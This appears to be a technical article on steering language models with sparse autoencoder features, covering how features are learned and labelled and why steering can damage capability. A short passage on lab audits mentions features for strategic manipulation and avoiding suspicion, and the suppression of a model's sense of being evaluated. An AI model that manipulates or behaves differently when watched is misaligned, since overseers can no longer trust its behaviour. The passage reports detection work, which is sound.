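# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features, and the cost to general capability

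## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what steering does with it

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes partway through its work (its activations), without changing its weights or the prompt. One way to decide what to change is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that breaks the activations into many separate directions, called features. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a language or a mistake in computer code, and turning one up tends to push the output towards that thing.

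### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in sequence. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a step called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

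The running vector at each token is called the residual stream. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 36 layers (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*). *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. A single layer usually contributes only a small fraction of the total, so even a large error in its contribution does limited harm, while a large error in the stream itself does a lot. The steering described here adds directly to the stream, so whatever it adds can reach every later layer, whether the model is writing about bridges or doing arithmetic.

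Most work on SAEs assumes that the stream carries far more than a few thousand concepts. The reasoning starts with word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender were a direction in the space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suppose that networks represent concepts this way in general, with each concept having its own direction and the distance along it measuring how strongly the concept is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that models use this to store more concepts than they have dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly.

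When features have overlapping directions, they interfere with each other, so the presence of one concept also registers faintly on its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see when fitting in more features outweighs this interference. In one case the network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. At 90% sparsity, with each feature usually absent, it kept all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions were then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registered on each neighbour at about 0.31, the cosine of that angle. This error does little harm because two neighbours are seldom present together. Real models have thousands of dimensions,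 which leaves room for much smaller overlaps, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation to begin with.

### The dictionary

If the hypothesis holds, no single number in the stream means much by itself, since each mixes many concepts. An SAE is an attempt to undo the mixing. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the residual stream at one layer, and train a network with a single hidden layer to rebuild each recorded vector x from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write the two steps as

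$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The outcome, a, is a long list with one number per feature. That number is the feature's activation, which is never negative and measures how strongly the feature is present at that token. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, a vector as long as the residual stream, and the decoder adds these directions up in proportion to their activations. With $d_i$ for the direction of feature i and M for the number of features, the original vector comes apart as

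$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_M d_M + e$$

where e is the reconstruction error, the part of the model's activity that the SAE fails to rebuild. Training pushes e down while holding the number of active features low.

A feature has two halves. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an encoder view, which concerns the inputs that activate a feature, from a decoder view, which concerns the direction the feature contributes. People usually name a feature from the encoder side, by reading the passages that activate it most, but when they steer, they add the decoder direction to the model. Training ties the two halves together only loosely, because He and colleagues start the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and then let the two sets of weights diverge.

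The dictionary size M is far larger than the number of dimensions in the stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at any one token. These accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so up to 35% could be left in the error term. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million live features. Most features did not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of those sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3.

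SAEs differ mainly in the function σ. The original choice, ReLU, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it needs a training penalty to limit the number of active features. TopK keeps the K largest activations at each token and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any value below it, which lets the number of active features vary from token to token.

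Training a full set of these dictionaries takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum and colleagues trained over 400 SAEs, with more than 30 million features in total, using more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. Most academic work on steering therefore relies on a few public collections and is limited to the models they cover. The table compares three of these collections with the Claude dictionaries; "B" stands for billions of parameters.

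| SAEs | Language models | Features per dictionary | Function σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet (proprietary), middle layer | 1M, 4M, 34M | ReLU |
| Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, every layer; 27B, selected layers | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope, He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, every layer | 32K, 128K | TopK |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B, every layer | 32K to 128K | TopK, with K at 50 or 100 |

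Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the Gemma collection to every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Anyone can browse and try its features on the website Neuronpedia.

### Adding a direction

In its simplest form, steering takes one decoder direction d and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream h at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

α is the steering strength. A positive value amplifies the feature and a negative value suppresses it. Where the decoder directions have length 1, as in the SAEs of Lieberum and colleagues, the stream moves by a distance of |α|. The later layers process h' as they would any other vector, and setting α to zero leaves the original model unchanged. This version of steering doesn't use the encoder, but others do. Clamping, for example, fixes the feature's activation at a set value whatever the input.

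The formula works for any direction, not only those from an SAE. An earlier method builds a steering vector from contrasting examples. It averages the residual stream over texts that show some behaviour and over texts that do not, then subtracts one average from the other. This method needs labelled examples but no SAE, and the vector also captures any other differences between the two sets of texts. An SAE's directions are learned without labelled examples, before anyone chooses a behaviour to steer. However, as Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) points out, someone has to pay to train the SAE. Someone also has to find the right feature among thousands or millions.

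In practice the two approaches mix. The Qwen Team describes choosing features by comparing their activations on positive and negative examples, which reintroduces labels at the selection stage. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, wanted to control which language a model writes in. They collected features that were active throughout texts in a given language, such as Portuguese, and discarded those that were also active on random strings of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually left fewer than five features. They then summed the decoder directions of the strongest remaining features, weighted by average activation, to get a single steering vector.

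### Golden Gate Claude

Interest in feature steering largely dates from one demonstration in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature in their largest dictionary that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though they had trained the SAE only on text. When they clamped the feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours that week. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when asked how to spend ten dollars, the chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

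Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change", and contrasted it with further training and with a hidden instruction to pretend to be a bridge. Although the intervention was narrow, the model mentioned the bridge in replies to most queries, relevant or not, and Anthropic warned users to expect odd behaviour.

Two lesser-known trials by Templeton and colleagues are more relevant to capability. They clamped a feature for errors in code to three times its maximum, and the model produced an error message for a program that had nothing wrong with it. They also clamped a feature for addition to five times its maximum and showed the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model described the function as returning a sum and gave the answer as 3. The experimenters picked these features by hand and were looking for these effects, but if steering can make a right answer wrong on purpose, it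 could presumably also do so by accident.

### Who steers with features in 2026

Interpretability researchers use steering to test their explanations of features. A feature's label is a guess based on the passages that activate it, and if turning the feature up has no related effect on the output, the guess is at best incomplete. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats automatically generated names as hypotheses and subjects them to causal tests. Laboratories also use interpretability tools to audit models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to draw on them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, lists SAE features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, among others. Anthropic used these features largely as detectors, for instance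 to flag transcripts from training. It also intervened on the model as a check. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being under evaluation to see whether its behaviour changed.

Developers of open models use steering for more everyday purposes. When a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt, the Qwen Team ranked the active features, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, which restored an English answer. The team also amplified repetition features to generate examples of endless looping, which is otherwise rare, so that training could penalise it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) lists other applications, including changing when a model refuses a request and which knowledge it uses.

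AI agents can now do some of the searching for features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents a dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT and asked them to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts. The top agent scored 92.9 out of 100 at picking features that respond to the right texts, close to the human experts' 98.9. On steering, which tests whether a feature can make the model produce the concept, the highest agent score was 31.5, and even the experts scored only 57.8.

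SAEs also have more alternatives than they did in 2024. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate internal activity directly into sentences in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and used the method in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Shone and Dunlap (2026) steer open models with single neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which requires neither a dictionary nor labels. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing whole models, towards work with nearer-term safety benefits.

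Someone who suppresses a Chinese-language feature wants the English answer to be as good as it would have been without steering. Arad and colleagues accordingly define steering as a minimal change that adds or removes one concept's influence and keeps the text coherent. Anthropic's October 2024 study tested whether steering damages a model's broader abilities, and found that moderate strengths did little harm to test scores while larger ones could make the model unusable. A moderate strength is useful only if it still produces the intended behaviour, so the question is whether steering with a feature can change one behaviour and leave the rest of the model intact.

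## How features are learned and labelled without reference to behaviour

An SAE learns only to reconstruct a model's recorded activations. Its training does not use the text the model went on to write, so researchers who steer with an SAE feature are using it for something its training did not measure.

### The training loss

Templeton and colleagues trained their Claude dictionaries to minimise the following quantity, averaged over recorded activation vectors x:

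$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which sums the activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, and scales the total by λ. Without the length factor, the network could reduce the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder direction long, which would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) prevents this by constraining the lengths directly. It also points out that the penalty pulls activations below their correct values even when a perfect reconstruction is available. TopK SAEs avoid this problem because they need no sparsity penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), their loss is the reconstruction error alone.

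Neither loss includes the model's next token, the correctness of its answer or a label for its behaviour, though some variants of the method add a term for the model's output. Training favours directions that reduce the error over a lot of text without much loss of sparsity. If two directions account for the same amount of activity equally often, they affect the loss equally, even if later layers depend heavily on one and ignore the other. A direction with a small activation but a large effect on the output may even be less likely to be learned than either, because leaving it out barely increases the error.

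Templeton and colleagues describe the loss as only a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour. In their experience, dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable features, but they had little confidence that the loss was the best objective.

### What training without labels finds

Learning features without supervision requires no labelled examples, and one dictionary can serve any number of later questions. The dictionary can also contain features that nobody thought to look for, whereas someone building a steering vector from contrasting examples has to think of the category first. For example, Templeton and colleagues noticed a code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". It was also active on the same misspelling in C and Scheme, but not in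 an English sentence about turning "rihgt". Further checks showed that it responded to division by zero, array overflows and text added to a number.

Features whose decoder directions are close together tend to have related meanings. For example, the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature include features for Alcatraz and the Presidio. A person who has found one relevant feature can therefore search its neighbours for others.

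However, even a large dictionary lacks features for some concepts the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often the training text mentioned it. They estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion live features. Larger dictionaries also divide subjects more finely. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Someone looking for a feature that matches a particular behaviour may therefore find none or many.

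### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered directions without names. A dictionary can have millions of them, so researchers use language models to do most of the naming, in three steps.

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record where each feature is active. *Group-SAE* (2024) used 10 million tokens.
2. Show a language model some excerpts and ask it to describe what activates the feature. In *Group-SAE* the model saw ten excerpts that activated the feature and ten random ones, each 32 tokens long.
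3. Give the description to a second model, or a second copy of the same one, and ask it to predict where the feature is active in other excerpts. In detection scoring it judges whole excerpts. In fuzzing it sees excerpts with certain tokens marked, and judges whether those tokens fit the description.

Labelling features is cheap. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, including $45 for testing the descriptions.

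A description written only from a feature's strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all fitted their labels well, but the match was looser for weaker ones. The bridge feature, for example, responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more recent protocol, in which the model writing the description sees excerpts from every quarter of the activation range, and the description is tested on excerpts from separate articles. To make the test harder, some of the excerpts that don't activate the feature do activate another with a similar decoder direction. Two different models write descriptions and test each other's.

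Even a high fuzzing score is, on its own, weak evidence that a feature's label is good. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The program that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the inactive excerpts and 1.9 in the active ones. A rule that only counted marks, given the number in the inactive excerpts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838. Chen doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong, and the descriptions do carry information. On text cut without such clues, one commercial scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them.

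Even a perfect test of this kind would cover only the text that a feature responds to. No step changes the feature and checks what the model then writes, so the label's implied claim about steering goes untested. Templeton and colleagues tested that claim in separate experiments, and for the code-error feature it was correct. When they clamped the feature to a large negative value and showed Claude the function with the misspelled variable, the model predicted the output that the correct code would have given. A label can therefore match a feature's effect, but the experimenters had picked out this feature and studied it closely, so the result is little evidence about the thousands of labels that no one has checked.

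### Searching by activity

Someone who wants to steer a behaviour usually starts with a list of candidate features, and the simplest searches select features only by how active they are. To see whether Claude had a feature for a concept, Templeton and colleagues entered a single phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features at the last token. A model then described these features, and a person judged whether any description fitted the concept. Researchers have also used a single prompt to search for refusal features.

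A contrastive search finds features by comparing two sets of texts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 texts with worked reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They ranked the features by the difference between the average values for the two sets, divided by the typical spread (Cohen's d). Ranking by how much more often a feature was active on the reasoning texts gave similar results.

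Such searches can go wrong even with unlimited text. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, but only the second affects the output. Every statistic computed from their activity will link the first to the output just as strongly, yet adding the first feature's direction will have no effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses a case like this to illustrate a general result. Running a model on ordinary text shows how it responds to the combinations of feature activity that occur in that text. Steering usually pushes the model towards combinations that do not occur, where its effect could be of any size and either sign and still be consistent with those observations.

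Guo and colleagues also tested how well a feature's activity predicts the effect of intervening on it in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a regression of the model's output on each feature's activity, used it to predict the effect of setting the feature to zero, and compared the prediction with the actual effect. Depending on the model, the regression got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases (counting a prediction of no effect as wrong), against 91–97% for predictions from the model's own gradients. For example, when Gemma-2-9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", whereas removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They still recommend activity scores for finding candidate features, but not for predicting what an intervention will do.

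### Decomposing a steering vector

A third way to find candidates starts from a steering vector that already works. The vector has the same length as the residual stream, so it can be passed through the SAE's encoder to see which features are active. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, built from 340 pairs of contrasting prompts for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. Four of the five most active features were the same when they encoded a vector of zeros instead. The top feature had an activation of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros.

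A steering vector is so much shorter than the model's ordinary activations that the encoder's learned offset dominates the result. Lengthening the vector doesn't help, because the offset is trained to cancel a component that ordinary activations contain whatever the prompt. The steering vector lacks this component, since subtracting one average from another removes it.

A more serious problem is that an SAE's activations cannot be negative. Of the features that were active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set, so an accurate decomposition of the steering vector would subtract them. The SAE's decomposition leaves them out. Pointing the steering vector away from one feature can also activate a different one. One feature that was active on the negative prompts had a decoder direction nearly opposite to that of another feature (a cosine of −0.82). The steering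 vector pointed away from the first and therefore towards the second, so the second activated in the SAE even though it had rarely been active on either set.

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activity separately and then subtracting, which allows negative values but introduces the SAE's error twice. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead train a small new SAE on the differences between the two. They also name its directions differently, by steering with each one and having a language model compare the steered and unsteered answers. The names therefore describe each direction's effect on the answers, but the method needs labelled positive and negative examples.

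### A label and the effect of steering

If a label describes what a feature does, turning the feature up should produce more of what the label names, and turning it down should produce less. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested this over a range of strengths. They gave three small open models introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and practical ones about recipes and car repairs. They found features that were much more active on the introspective answers, and labelled each feature from the answers that activated it most. They labelled one Qwen3-1.7B feature "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that most activated it tended to open with remarks about having no personal thoughts or emotions.

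Steering did not support the label. The table shows the share of answers to questions about the model's identity that included a disclaimer at each steering strength. For scale, the residual stream had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

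Turning the feature up made disclaimers rarer. At +500 the model tended to write about contemplation and introspection instead, but only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Because the text was of such poor quality, this case is weak evidence that the direction has a second coherent meaning.

A cleaner result comes from a feature of Gemma-2-2B whose label was also about AI disclaimers, along with comparisons to humans. Steering it at a strength of −200 reduced disclaimers from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But it also raised the share of answers written as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which could not be expected from the label. The writing stayed about as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that such labels describe the conditions in which a feature is active,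 not the axis along which it changes the output.

How often this happens is unknown. Another Qwen feature, labelled as being about humans creating art, behaved much more simply, with the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rising from 0% to 98.6% as steering strength increased from −1000 to +500. An automatic screen of 50 Qwen features flagged only one possible switch of meaning, which was garbled text, but Qwen's writing was already breaking down at the strengths where a switch might have appeared. The original Qwen label, about disclaimers, was also questionable. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the feature from its unsteered examples, it produced labels such as "introspective reflection" instead. A contemplative voice is much less surprising under that label, so some of the mismatch may come from careless labelling rather than a limit of labelling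 by activity.

They also suppressed three Qwen features together, labelled as being about philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. With all three suppressed at that strength, 7 of 72 answers kept their format but filled it with invented codes, including a recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Random directions that moved the residual stream about as far did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features never did, though they often caused looping. The three labels give no reason to expect an effect on recipes. The joint effect was less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where one feature did about as much harm as three when the total push was equal. Even there, suppressing features damaged practical answers, while equally strong pushes in random directions did not.

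### Supposed reasoning features

Features for reasoning would be an obvious target for making a model more capable. Ma and colleagues ran their contrastive search on 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, across six open models, and kept the top 100 features from each. They then asked whether these features respond to reasoning itself or only to words that often accompany it.

They first inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or short phrases into ordinary web text. This raised the activation noticeably (a Cohen's d of at least 0.2) for 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. For those that did not respond, they used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what the feature detected and to look for cases where it did not track reasoning. The model wrote text without reasoning that would activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the feature no longer activated.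 It had up to ten rounds, and could stop early after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way passed this test. Many turned out to respond to openers such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

This standard is demanding, because a determined search for counterexamples might rule out a feature for almost any abstract concept. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning could be spread over many features, or mixed with verbal cues in a single feature. The word-insertion result is harder to dismiss, because the same few words that activate a feature in a proof also activate it in unrelated web text.

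They also offer a reason why an SAE might favour such cues. Suppose that the activity during reasoning is

$$h = c\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over many other directions. Even with a perfect dictionary for this activity, the sparsity penalty shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and drops any smaller than that. Take c = b = 1, λ = 0.2 and 900 varying directions. Each varying coefficient is then typically about 0.03, well below the cut-off of 0.1, and by their bound less than 0.3% of the varying part's energy survives. The cue comes through at 0.9. This is a simplified model of one step in an SAE, not of how a real one trains, but it shows how a sparsity penalty can keep the cue and lose the reasoning.

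Finally, they steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with the three highest-ranked features from one search, adding each at twice its maximum activation. They measured the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

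None of the features improved either score. Ma and colleagues call the changes minimal in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with the GPQA results. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and steering with two of the features took the model below that. A score of 13.6% suggests that the model was often failing to give a usable answer, not just reasoning less well. The test is small, with one steering strength and no random direction for comparison, so it can't show whether the harm came from these particular features or would come from any push of that size. All three features had ranked at the top for being active on reasoning text, and steering with them lowered the GPQA score by anywhere from under 5 points to more than 24.

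## Choosing features by their effect on the output

Searching for features by their activity finds those that respond to a behaviour, which may not be the ones that produce it. Testing every feature by turning it up and reading what the model writes would be slow for a dictionary with millions of entries, so researchers have looked for faster ways to predict a feature's effect on the output. Some of these methods need no data on the model's behaviour, while others need thousands of graded answers.

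### Input features and output features

A feature's decoder direction gives a first clue to its effect. After the last layer, a model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights (the unembedding matrix), which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Higher logits become higher probabilities. The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. For a decoder direction $d_i$ it gives

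$$\ell(d_i) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d_i)$$

where LN is the normalisation. The tokens with the highest logits are those that the direction would favour if it reached the end of the model unchanged. Arad and colleagues take the top 20 as the feature's list of favoured tokens, L.

They use this list to separate input features, which mainly detect a pattern in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly change the tokens it produces. To calculate a feature's input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences that activate it strongly and note the token in each where it is most active. With T for the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also on the list:

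$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. They then find the token from L that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

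$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is almost exactly 1 for any token near the top. The favoured tokens also have very little probability under a neutral prompt before steering. The output score is therefore close to the probability of the highest-ranked favoured token after steering.

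Two Gemma 2 features illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, favours spellings of "primary" and is most active on that word. Its input score is 0.822 and its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it after "She saw a", moderate strengths did not bring up the concept, and a high strength made the model repeat "school". The later layers seem to use this feature as a sign that "primary" has just occurred, and predict what usually follows. The other feature, in layer 22, favours "hair" and its variants, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. At its best strength, the model wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "hair".

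To see how common each type is, Arad and colleagues sampled 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, or 2,600 and 4,200 features in total. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to promote words that go with their top token instead of the token itself. For example, steering with a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses".

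They then steered with each feature after 50 openings, at 12 strengths, and counted how many favoured tokens appeared in each continuation of up to 20 tokens. For each feature, they used the strength that best balanced this count against the fluency of the text. The average count was about 0.5–0.6 over all features, and rose to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Even a threshold of 0.01, which removed about 60% of the features, raised the average by around 0.4. Some of this improvement comes from avoiding early layers, but unfiltered features from late layers averaged only about 0.8.

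This test somewhat favours the output score, because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens. A feature that makes "hair" very likely after one neutral prompt will probably also make it appear after 50 others. But filtering by output score also improved results on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered text. Counting tokens works better for concepts than for dispositions such as honesty, because honest answers have no distinctive vocabulary. A feature that promotes "honest" and "truth" might make a model talk about honesty without making it more truthful.

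### Effects that depend on the prompt

An output score from a single prompt may not show how a feature affects the output in other contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-2B, each in up to 64 contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Across three SAEs, they had enough data on 10,632 features related to facts about cities, and only 25 of these changed the logits in one consistent direction.

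Some features are active throughout tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to groups of words and the model had to give the right label. Removing nine such features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine others that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. These features clearly matter to the task, yet almost none of the features of this kind had a consistent effect on the logits, presumably because the right answer is a different token each time. Without a consistent effect, a feature can't be described by a fixed list of favoured tokens.

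Removing a feature is a much smaller change than the strong amplification used to calculate its output score, and amplification that strong may have more uniform effects across prompts. So these results don't show that output scores are wrong, but they are a reason to calculate them on more than one prompt.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, do without the list of favoured tokens. They measure how concentrated the model's prediction is on its k likeliest tokens:

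$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

Wang and colleagues calculate $C_k$ with and without amplifying a feature, and choose the features that raise or lower it most. On three small models, these features had steering scores 52.52% higher on average than features chosen by output score. The steering score combines a judge's ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. They also divided their ranking into tiers and kept whichever tier steered best for each SAE, which may explain some of the gain. The change in $C_k$ measures how much a prediction changes but not what it changes to, so a feature that scrambles the prediction could rank as highly as one that changes the subject.

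The same experiments give further evidence that label quality is a weak predictor of steering performance. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs and scored each on how well its labels predicted where its features would be active. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with better labels also steered better (Kendall's τ = 0.298), compared with the 50% expected if there were no relationship. The relationship between label quality and steering disappeared when they selected features by their effect on the model's prediction.

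If there is a particular output to change, such as the probability of a correct answer, gradients offer another estimate. A backward pass calculates how sensitive that output is to a small push in any direction at a given layer. If $\nabla F$ is this gradient, then adding $\alpha d_i$ should change the output by about

$$\alpha\, d_i^{\top} \nabla F$$

so a single pass gives an estimate for every feature in the dictionary. Guo and colleagues, whose gradients were good at predicting the effect of removing a feature, found that they were almost exact for small steering steps too. When the push matched the feature's maximum activation, the predicted direction was still right in nearly all cases. At five times the maximum, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half. Golden Gate Claude used ten times the maximum, so gradients may help to choose a feature for steering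 of that kind but can't say much about the result.

### Reading downstream connections

A feature in the middle of a model affects the output largely through later features. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic therefore list the later features that each feature feeds into. They use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features read from one layer and write to later ones. The weights determine how strongly one feature can influence another, but a strong connection matters little if the two are rarely active together. Goel and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how the two features occur together in ordinary text.

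Goel and colleagues' main example is the question "What is the color of grass?". Two features in similar middle layers are active on this prompt. Similar texts activate them most strongly, and the tokens they promote under the logit lens are nearly all related to green. But suppressing the first feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. Their connections explain why. The first feeds into features for colour names in many languages, including one that promotes the word "green". The second feeds into features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours, which suggests it should matter when the answer is a code. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the model's answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

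They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to change the answer. The error is 0 if the right feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average ranking error |
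|---|---|
| Texts that most activate it | 0.457 |
| These texts and the tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| These texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

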